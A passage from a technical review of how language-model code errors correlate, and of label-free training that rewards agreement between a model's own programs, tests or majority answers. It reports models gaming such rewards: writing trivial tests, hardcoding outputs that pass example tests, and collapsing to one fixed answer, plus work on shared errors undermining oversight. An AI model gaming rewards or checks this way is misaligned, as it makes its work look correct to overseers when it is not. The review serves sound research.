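| Shared or mixed feature | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
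| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In votes among three programs, all twelve models had higher effectiveness when combined with other models than when combined only with more of their own samples. For the pair with the lowest *Z*, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, effectiveness was 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, effectiveness was negative with five programs, so voting did worse than an average single program.

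Groups from a single model nevertheless had higher absolute reliability (0.94 with five programs, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups). The stronger models passed the basic tests more often, so they supplied more of the single-model groups.

No combination of models beat the best single one. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the best single model before paying for several. Identifying that model requires trusted tests, at least on similar tasks. Someone whose tests show that one model is clearly better could submit its program and investigate when the other models' programs disagree with it, without letting them outvote it.

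The simulated vote is also stricter than some of the rules used in code-writing systems. If three of five programs fail a test, the group fails it, even when the three wrong outputs all differ and the two correct programs agree. A plurality vote would choose the correct output in that case, so it could produce larger gains than the study reports.

### Sixteen failure patterns and one main cause

The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems, mostly problems where failures overlapped the most or the least. In one problem with little overlap, the program had to work out whether values in a grid were connected. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, so they could not distinguish two grids with the same dimensions but different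 layouts. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, wrote 11 of the 34.

Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. That seems too pessimistic for a tester who compares outputs, because programs with different failure patterns still disagree, even when their faults have a common cause. But the common cause makes the programs more likely to fail together on inputs nobody has tried.

On problems where failures overlapped a lot, the programs failed in the same way on the same inputs. On one problem, many programs repeated a loop *K* times instead of calculating the answer directly, so they ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. On another, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory for local variables. Some of the strongest correlations in the study therefore come from timeouts and crashes,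 which are easy to detect.

### What the choice of problems and models leaves out

The researchers removed easy and very hard problems, keeping those where voting has the most room to help or fail. On the 342 easy problems, most programs were right, so trusting agreement would usually have been safe. On the 824 very hard ones, most programs were badly wrong, and the study does not show whether they were wrong in the same way. Someone who gives a model a new task does not know in advance which of these groups the task belongs to.

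The study left out the largest models, partly because of cost. The problems date from 2021 or earlier, so some may have been in the models' training data. But memorised solutions would mostly be correct, and the analysis of coincident failures excludes correct programs.

Contest problems also have precise descriptions. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, because programmers have little to misread. Shared misreadings could be more common on ordinary, vaguely worded requests.

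### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

The study counts coincident failures, not shared wrong outputs, which are the ones that comparison misses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two quantities. For two models, they define

- *J*, the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is;
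- *E*, the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong.

The product *J* × *E* is the share of errors that comparison misses. Suppose at least one of two programs is wrong on 40 inputs, both are wrong on 20 of those, and their wrong outputs match on five of the 20. Then *J* is 20/40, or 0.5, *E* is 5/20, or 0.25, and comparison misses five of the 40 cases, or 12.5%. *E* is the chance that two wrong outputs match, written as *c* in the earlier calculation of what a match is worth. The 224-problem study provides evidence about *J* but none about *E*.

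Most measurements of *E* come from question answering. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in one collection of questions and 42% in the other. Some pairs agreed far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

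### Why figures from multiple choice may not carry over to programs

A multiple-choice question shows every model the same few wrong answers, usually chosen to be tempting, while a model writing a program sees no such list. Models may also favour options in certain positions, which Ding gives as one cause of false agreement and which has no counterpart in a program's output. A tester can also compare two programs on thousands of inputs, whereas a quiz question provides only one answer from each model to compare.

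*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared four models from different companies. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, 0.4% of 500 easier mathematics problems, and 14.3% of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Liu attributes the last figure to the format, which forces wrong answers to coincide.

The format cannot be the whole explanation. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions with four options, and on 4.0% of olympiad problems without options. The science questions were hard for the models, which rarely all agreed on an answer. When they did agree, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the easier mathematics problems.

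Liu also tested programs on HumanEval+. When every model's program behaved identically on a shared set of inputs, the programs passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, so about one unanimous result in 21 was wrong. When the programs' behavior differed, the pass rate was 52.9%. The tasks are short and fairly easy, and the error rate for unanimous results may be low more because the programs were often right than because the wrong ones behaved differently from each other.

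*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) measures this more directly and reports that disagreement between sampled programs detected more than two-thirds of the incorrect ones. For the rest, fewer than a third, the compared programs gave the same outputs on every input tried. The detection rate rose with more programs and more inputs. The undetected errors fit poorly with the premise, stated in *UCoder* (2025), that correct programs produce identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

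On some tasks, wrong programs might match even more often than wrong quiz answers do. Extra inputs do not distinguish two programs that misread the task in the same way, and some tasks have few possible outputs or a natural default, such as zero. For programs, *c* probably varies so much between tasks that no single figure, from quizzes or from code, would be safe to use.

### Whether mixing models removes shared errors

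For claims that are simply true or false, *c* is always 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this simple case to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

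The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time (4% from the first term and 5.8% from the second). Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce shared errors to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that accept only 16% of false claims would reduce them more, to 7.4%.

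Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 open models from five families, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairs of models from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but their shared errors were only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, shared errors were slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Two families had only one model each, both less accurate, so these models counted only in the cross-family pairs. Without them, the second type of probe showed no difference.

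Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and sets of claims, so model family is a poor guide to choosing a pair. Choosing well normally requires trusted answers, but Tieman and Markou found a partial substitute. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. The researchers then shuffled the characters in each response, which preserves its length and mix of characters, and subtracted the part of the effect that they could predict from the shuffled text.

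On ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose responses were less alike in structure tended to share fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for this structural difference gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally accurate groups. When four of the five models had to agree, the chosen groups answered fewer questions than the other groups and were right about as often when they did answer.

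The 224-problem study gives stronger support for mixing models on code, where effectiveness rose from 0.27 to 0.44. Liu's results also support mixing models. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On one year's competition mathematics problems, a vote of four models was right 70.0% of the time, and a vote of 32 samples from a single model 43.3%. But that set has only 30 problems, and Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the best model when the models are very unequal.

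### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, say that they do. Their measure, called CAPA, starts from how often two models give the same answer and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

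Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had a higher κ. Models gave only slightly more similar answers to harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. Kim and colleagues used a different measure and also found that more accurate models were more alike. On the four-option questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average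 agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs. Their stronger models overlapped less with other models, while the weaker ones failed in more similar ways. The measures differ in what they count and what they account for.

| Measure | What counts as a match | What it allows for | What can still raise it |
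|---|---|---|---|
| *Z*, for programs | both fail the same test | how many tests each program fails | tests that are hard for every program |
| Agreement when both are wrong | the same wrong answer | accuracy, by ignoring right answers | tempting wrong options |
| CAPA | the same answer, right or wrong | accuracy and the number of options | tempting options and hard questions |
| Tieman and Markou's measure | the same wrong answer, when at least one model is wrong | accuracy and how often other models' wrong answers match | hard questions |

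CAPA's chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers from two different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption predicts, so part of a high κ may only reflect that many models tend to choose the same wrong option. But after correction for chance, the two measures ranked pairs of models in almost the same order, so Goel and colleagues' trend would probably hold with either measure.

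Goel and colleagues also compared strong models only with other strong ones, while Nogueira and colleagues compared them with all the other models. Their least correlated pair was the strongest model, GPT-OSS, and a middling one. Strong models also avoid simple faults, such as slow loops, that several weak models share. Strong models' programs may therefore fail on different tests from weak models' programs, even if two strong models still give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In quizzes, errors in the official answers could add to this agreement, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

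Even if *c* does rise with accuracy, agreement between stronger models can still be better evidence. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4 for two weaker models, while *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.8 for two stronger ones. If the models in each pair fail independently, an agreed answer is right 85% of the time for the weaker pair and 99% for the stronger pair. If they are always right or wrong together, the figures are 79% and 92%. How often models fail together matters a great deal, as we can see from the two collections of questions that Kim and colleagues used. Wrong answers matched less often in the second collection, where most questions had ten options, but models were wrong together far more often. As a result, Gorbett and colleagues note, pairs gave the same wrong answer on 17.7% of all questions in the second collection, compared with 9.2% in the first.

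## ZeroCoder: training a model on agreement between its own code and tests

CodeT and B4 choose among programs that a model has already written, without changing the model. ZeroCoder (Fan et al., April 2026) uses the selector's choice as a training reward, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like the chosen ones. Its basic form is label-free, meaning that it needs no known-correct solutions or tests for the training problems. But if the programs and tests share a mistake, the selector could choose programs that contain it, and training would then make the mistake more common.

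### One training step

A single model writes both the programs and the tests. For each problem, a step works as follows.

1. The model writes eight programs. In separate requests it writes eight tests, each of which can contain several checks.
2. The system runs the programs on the tests to get a passing matrix.
3. A selector picks the programs presumed correct. Fan and colleagues tried CodeT's rule, two settings of B4, and a simple count of tests passed.
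4. Each selected program earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. The system draws one selected program at random and uses it to score the tests, as if it were a reference implementation.
6. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group of eight and makes above-average outputs more likely. It alternates between the two roles, updating the model as a programmer in one step and as a tester in another.

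If the selector picks all eight programs, none of them is above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Fan and colleagues therefore filtered the problems before training. They had the untrained model attempt 5,000 problems from the APPS collection and kept only those whose passing matrix had a rank of at least 2. Rank measures how many independent patterns a table contains. It is 0 if no program passes any test, and 1 if all the programs that pass any test pass the same ones. About half of the problems had rank 0, and between 990 and 1,396 remained after filtering, depending on the model.

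This filter removes problems on which every program and every test contains the same mistake, because every program then passes every test. It keeps problems on which a mistake is common but not universal. The matrix in the earlier date example has rank 2, so that problem would stay in the training set, and both CodeT and B4 would reward the three wrong programs.

### Why the tests need altered programs

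A test earns 1 if the selected program passes it. If that were the whole reward, the model could earn it every time by writing tests that accept any program, such as a check that true equals true. The selector couldn't use these tests to separate right programs from wrong ones.

The second part of the reward discourages such tests. A tool makes small changes to the selected program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and produces about 13 altered copies on average. The test earns more if more of these copies fail it:

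reward = (1 if the selected program passes) + λ × (share of altered copies that fail).

The system subtracts 1 if the test cannot run. The weight λ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so the model first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones.

Take below_threshold again, the task of checking that every number in a list is below *t*. A correct program goes through the list, returns false if it finds a number greater than or equal to *t*, and returns true at the end. Suppose the tool makes three altered copies. One replaces "greater than or equal to" with "greater than", or the reverse, one returns false at the end, and one returns true instead of false inside the loop. The table gives each test's reward at the start of training, when λ is 1. In the last column, the selected program wrongly uses "greater than".

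| Test | Selected program is correct | Selected program accepts a number equal to *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any program | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 with *t* = 5 gives true | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1, 5 with *t* = 5 gives false (right) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 5 with *t* = 5 gives true (wrong) | 0.33 | 1.67 |

The test of the special case earns the most reward when the selector picks the correct program, as intended, but the wrong test earns the most when the selector picks a wrong one. Part of the wrong test's reward then comes from failing the correct program, which is now one of the altered copies. The altered copies stop the tests from becoming trivial, but they also strengthen the tests' agreement with whatever program the selector picked.

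The published formula would also reward a test that rejects every program. Such a test would earn λ, because all the altered copies fail it, and by the end of training λ is more than a trivial test earns. The actual code may prevent this by not counting wrong tests. Before training, 82.5% of the smallest model's tests for LiveCodeBench were wrong, but Fan and colleagues report that its tests caught only 3% of altered copies. That figure would almost certainly have been much higher if wrong tests had counted.

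### What the training gained

Fan and colleagues trained three small models for 150 steps. The table shows the average percentage of problems the models solved on the first attempt on six sets: LiveCodeBench, MBPP, Codeforces and the three difficulty levels of APPS.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Fixed tests, written before training | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
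| New tests at each step, no training as a tester | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, most tests passed | 18.8 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| ZeroCoder, CodeT | 20.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 with β₀ = 10,000 | 19.5 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 with β₀ = 100,000 | 19.0 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| *ZeroCoder, B4 recalibrated on ten labelled problems* | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| *The same, without the altered copies* | 19.2 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
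| *Correct solutions and tests for every problem* | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The rows in italics used labelled problems. Without labels, ZeroCoder improved all three models with every selector. For the Coder model, training with correct solutions and tests added 8.5 points. CodeT's rule achieved about a fifth of that gain without labels, and the better B4 setting achieved 60% of it. For Qwen3-4B, CodeT's rule achieved 84% of the corresponding gain.

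Training on generated tests without improving the tester lowered all three scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were too weak to tell correct programs from plausible wrong ones as the programs improved. But unlike ZeroCoder, those two baselines also required a program to pass all the tests to earn a reward. The Coder model's tests were right 84.4% of the time on LiveCodeBench. At that rate, if errors are independent, a correct program would pass all of eight tests only 26% of the time. ZeroCoder's selectors can still choose a correct program that fails a few wrong tests.

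The results for Qwen3-4B also suggest that the selector matters, not just better tests. With CodeT's rule, its average score for test writing barely changed, from 49.8 to 50.3, but its code score rose by 4.2 points. With the same rule, however, the Coder model's tests became more accurate on LiveCodeBench (from 84.4% to 91.3%) and caught a larger share of altered copies (from 6.2% to 15.2%). With the B4 setting that gave the best code, they caught 20.1% of altered copies, but their accuracy fell to 75.2%.

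Some of the improvement may come from errors that are easy to remove. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the task is to group adjacent equal elements in a list. The Coder model's original program crashed because it tried to append one number to another. After training, the model wrote a correct program and a test for the empty list. A program that crashes will fail nearly every test, so even a poor selector should avoid rewarding it.

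The individual scores are uncertain by at least a few points, and Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs. The two B4 settings differ only in β₀, yet their scores for the Coder model differ by 3.5 points. In a further experiment, the fixed selectors also received correct rewards on ten labelled problems. The code score fell in eight of the 12 combinations of model and selector, although the extra information should have helped or at least done no harm. The better B4 setting's score on the Coder model fell from 39.8 to 37.1. The average gives 60 introductory APPS problems as much weight as 300 Codeforces problems, so solving one more introductory problem raises it by 0.28 points. Half of the average comes from APPS, the collection that supplied the training problems.

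### Selector drift and recalibration

A fixed selector may suit the model at the start of training but not later, because how well a selector works depends on how many of the programs and tests are correct, and training changes both.

To see whether this mattered, Fan and colleagues measured what share of the selected programs failed the official tests, using the same 300 training problems at several points during training. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose, even though the models' code scores improved overall. They call this selector drift.

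Their remedy is to recalibrate B4 before every step, using ten problems with known solutions and tests.

1. The current model writes programs and tests for the ten problems.
2. The system applies B4 to the resulting passing matrices with 80 combinations of β₀ and α.
3. It keeps the combination whose chosen programs pass the official tests on the most problems, and uses it to select programs in that training step.

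Ten problems allow only eleven scores, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. But sets of 50 or 100 labelled problems gave similar results. Recalibration took only 2% of the training time, compared with 48% for running programs on tests and 36% for making and running the altered copies.

With recalibration, the Coder model reached 42.2, close to the 43.2 it reached with correct solutions and tests for every problem. This training is no longer label-free, and the ten problems also supplied correct rewards, so the fairest comparison is with fixed selectors that used the same ten problems for rewards. The best of these reached 37.4 on the Coder model, 33.8 on Qwen3-4B and 19.7 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Recalibration beat them on all three models, so it probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

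Removing the altered copies from this version cut the Coder model's score from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above its score before training. The other two models lost 1.9 and 2.5 points. For the Coder model at least, recalibrating the selector seems to help little unless the tests separate good programs from bad ones.

A rising share of wrong selections may come from the model rather than the selector's settings. The model may have learned a mistake that the selector rewarded earlier, so that the mistake now appears in more of its programs and tests. Recalibration can correct this only if some combination of β₀ and α would change the selection, and no combination would in the example with the dates.

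### CURE and ground-truth tests

A year earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, had trained single models to write both programs and tests. Their system, CURE, needs no "ground-truth code", but its main training setting uses ground-truth tests for every problem, so that setting is not label-free. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, warn that a method without a reference implementation can still use reference supervision.

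In CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, so agreement with the generated tests plays no part in it. The ground-truth tests also divide the programs into correct and wrong ones, which the system uses to score each generated test:

- if every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it;
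- if any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

A test earns zero if it accepts everything or rejects everything. CURE has trusted tests to identify which of the model's own programs are wrong, so it can use those programs where ZeroCoder uses altered copies.

Wang, Yang and colleagues derived this reward from a condition for choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. In B4's notation, the condition is that

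μ = θ_y(1 − θ₁) − (1 − θ_y)θ₀

is greater than zero. The first term is the chance that a test favours a correct program over a wrong one, and the second is the chance that it favours the wrong one. If μ is positive, adding more tests makes the correct program almost certain to win. If μ is negative, more tests make it almost certain to lose. In the example with the dates, 40% of the tests are correct, the wrong programs fail all of those and they pass all the incorrect ones, so μ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This calculation, like B4's, treats the tests as independent.

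CURE raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by an average of 5.3 percentage points for two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The accuracy of the models' tests rose by 37.8 points. A simpler reward, which gave a test 1 if all the correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise, produced more lenient tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests under this reward, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

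Two later projects found the same weakness in simple rewards and also relied on trusted answers to fix it. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to write programs and tests, and checked the tests against reference solutions. When they rewarded tests only for being valid, the tests became trivial. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call this "permissiveness collapse" and reward each test by how well its results track the programs' scores on ground-truth tests.

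CURE also reports one experiment in which generated tests replaced the ground-truth ones. A 4-billion-parameter model already trained with CURE wrote the tests, which were then used to compute rewards for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps. The improvement was comparable to that from training on ground-truth tests.

This shows that generated tests can replace trusted ones on new training problems, but the method still relied on ground-truth tests at an earlier stage, to train the test writer. The test writer was also better at coding than the 14-billion-parameter model, despite being smaller. Before its CURE training, it solved 72.5% of the coding problems in the LiveBench collection at the first attempt, compared with 36.4% for the larger model. ZeroCoder's basic version has neither advantage, because the model learns from tests it writes itself and has not been trained on ground-truth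 tests.

### Longer training and shared mistakes

ZeroCoder's experiments provide good evidence that a small model can improve over a short training run based on agreement between its own programs and tests. The run's 150 steps used 32 problems each, for a total of 4,800 counting repeats, or three to five passes through the filtered set. The filter selected problems on which the programs and tests already varied in behavior, and the gains were smaller on unfiltered problems. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the programs and tests of larger models might share different mistakes.

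Other experiments suggest that ZeroCoder's 150-step runs may have been too short to reveal a collapse. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict what programs print, using tasks the model wrote itself, and rewarded it when its own answers agreed. Without a check that the programs ran and gave repeatable outputs, the answers came to agree almost completely within about 200 steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. With the check, training stayed stable. ZeroCoder may be more robust because it starts with problems written by people and rewards programs for results on tests.

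A rising training score would not by itself show that the model had improved on other problems. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write, compare and repair programs, with rewards that came from real tests. Between the first and sixth rounds, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 70%, but its score on HumanEval, which was not used in training, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. This was a single run and the fall was small, so it mainly shows that the two scores can diverge.

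The most direct evidence on shared mistakes comes from *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, in which Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote short specifications, each with a program and an input, and trained on its own answers when they matched the program's output. In the first round of one run, all 431 outputs that the researchers could check followed the misreading. After three rounds, the model answered at most 3% of the relevant questions correctly in each of four runs. The researchers acknowledge that this was nearly inevitable because they had also planted the misreading in the model's programs.

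When a copy of the model without the planted misreading wrote the programs that supplied the answers, the share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58%. Even then, the model followed a second planted misreading in almost every attempt, and this barely changed over six rounds in one run. The model trained only on tasks where at least one of its eight answers matched the supplied one, and it almost never gave the right answer. ZeroCoder has a similar limit, since a selector cannot reward a correct program if none of the eight is correct.

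Correcting the first misreading also introduced a new error. When *n* was missing from a list, the retrained model often also counted the nearest number above it, a mistake that questions about the original misreading would not reveal. Fan and colleagues did not track particular mistakes in this way. Their average scores show that ZeroCoder's models solved more problems, but not whether any misreading shared by the programs and tests became more or less common.

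## Rewarding the majority answer during training

ZeroCoder rewards a program for passing tests that the same model wrote. A simpler kind of label-free training needs no tests and rewards whichever answer is most common. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the method treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

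The gains on mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a competition for school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 48.6% to 63.7%. On science questions with four options, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the other five models in the main comparison gained between one and five percentage points.

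After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than a majority vote over 64 answers had been before training. The model had therefore learned to do more than give its old majority answer on the first try. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that some of the gain may be specific to Qwen models, which improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

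### One update with eight programs

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task. Five share the same wrong behaviour, and the other three are correct. The five get a reward of 1 because they are the majority, and the other three get 0. The training algorithm then normalizes each reward using the group's mean and standard deviation.

1. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or 0.484.
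3. Each wrong program gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77.
4. Each right program gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29.

As in ZeroCoder, training makes programs with above-average rewards more likely. With trusted tests, the correct programs would have received +1.29 and the incorrect ones −0.77, so the majority vote reversed the sign for all eight programs.

Let *q* be the share of wrong programs, and suppose the model can adjust only the log-odds of the wrong behaviour, ln(*q*/(1−*q*)). Each update then raises these log-odds by √(*q*(1−*q*)) times the learning rate. The table shows the effect of repeated updates with a learning rate of 1, ignoring random variation in sampling.

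| Updates | Wrong programs | Right programs | Chance that right programs win a majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 14% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 4% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | under 0.001% |

Agreement rises at every step while accuracy falls. At the start, a lucky sample could still push the model toward the right answer, but after five updates that would happen in about one of every 8,000 votes. The model stops learning from the task only when all eight programs agree. If the right programs lead by five to three instead, the two middle columns swap and the same update raises accuracy from 62.5% to 97%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, the probability of the leading answer approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

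Zuo and colleagues attribute TTRL's success partly to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 because it differs from a majority answer that is also wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer. The example with eight programs has no lucky hits because all the wrong programs behave alike.

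The 92% figure also makes the method look better than it is. Suppose one of eight programs is right, two share a mistake and five fail in five other ways. The two that agree win the vote. Five of the eight rewards are correct, since the five other failing programs are marked wrong, but the update makes only the two programs with the shared mistake more likely.

### Early gains and later collapse

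In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward for longer runs on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets and tested it on competition problems outside them. At its best, the model answered correctly about twice as often as before training. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained with the true answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. The model's accuracy on it at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few meaningless fragments of text and the final answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, because answers that are always the same always agree.

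Later work suggests that this also happens in other setups. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including votes and measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on engineering choices. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four confidence-based rewards on programming problems, which helped early in training but increasingly risked reinforcing wrong programs.

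Training on a small set of questions is less likely to cause collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw none on the 30 AIME questions, and suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question and then has nothing left to learn. With thousands of fresh problems, training keeps pushing the model towards agreement, and the easiest way to reach it becomes giving the same answer to every problem.

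Average scores can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training. Across their experiments, 21.6% of problems were ones the model could solve at first but got worse at, while only 0.7% were newly learned. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems although its average accuracy rose, while the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%. As in the table above, right answers had a chance early on and then lost it. Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training.

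### When wrong votes cancel and when they add up

The calculation with eight programs considers one task in isolation, but each training update combines hundreds of tasks. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

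Wrong votes did little harm there because they pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards and comparing the resulting update with the correct one. Their measure is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they are opposed. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the measure stayed at about 1. When they reversed 20% by length, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it fell to −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

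These experiments used mathematics problems, and the training runs lasted only 26 steps. After 20 steps, rewarding the majority answer had raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while rewarding the true answer had raised it to 84.5%.

A hardcoded program is a likely source of errors that do not cancel out. Suppose the description of the largest-sum task includes the list 2, −5, 4, 1 with its answer, 5. A hardcoded program returns 5 for that list and 0 for every other list. It passes the example test, so filtering on examples does not remove it.

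If only one of eight programs is hardcoded, it returns 0 on the fresh list 3, −1, 2, while the other seven return 4. The hardcoded program gets −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. If five of the eight are hardcoded, 0 becomes the majority answer, and the other three programs each get −1.29. This happens only because the hardcoded programs share a default value. If they instead returned 0, 1, −1, the first number and the last number, their outputs on the fresh list would all differ, and 4 would be the most common answer.

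A model can use the same trick on every task that comes with examples. Rewarding the trick by majority vote would then push the model in the same direction across the batch, much like the rule that reversed rewards by length. Returning 0 for every unfamiliar input is also close to what Shafayat and colleagues' model learned to do with the answer 1.

### Building a reward from the behaviour of programs

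A system can usually match correct answers to a mathematics problem by comparing the final numbers it extracts. Because correct programs rarely look the same, it has to run them and compare their outputs, so the vote depends on which inputs it uses.

*Majority Voting for Code Generation* also used its voting method as a training reward, with LiveCodeBench's official inputs but not its outputs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average success rate rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%. But the share of problems for which at least one of 64 programs was right fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. The uncertainties are about four points, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. The paper attributes the fall to a shortage of "lucky hits", because the model's wrong programs often agreed with each other.

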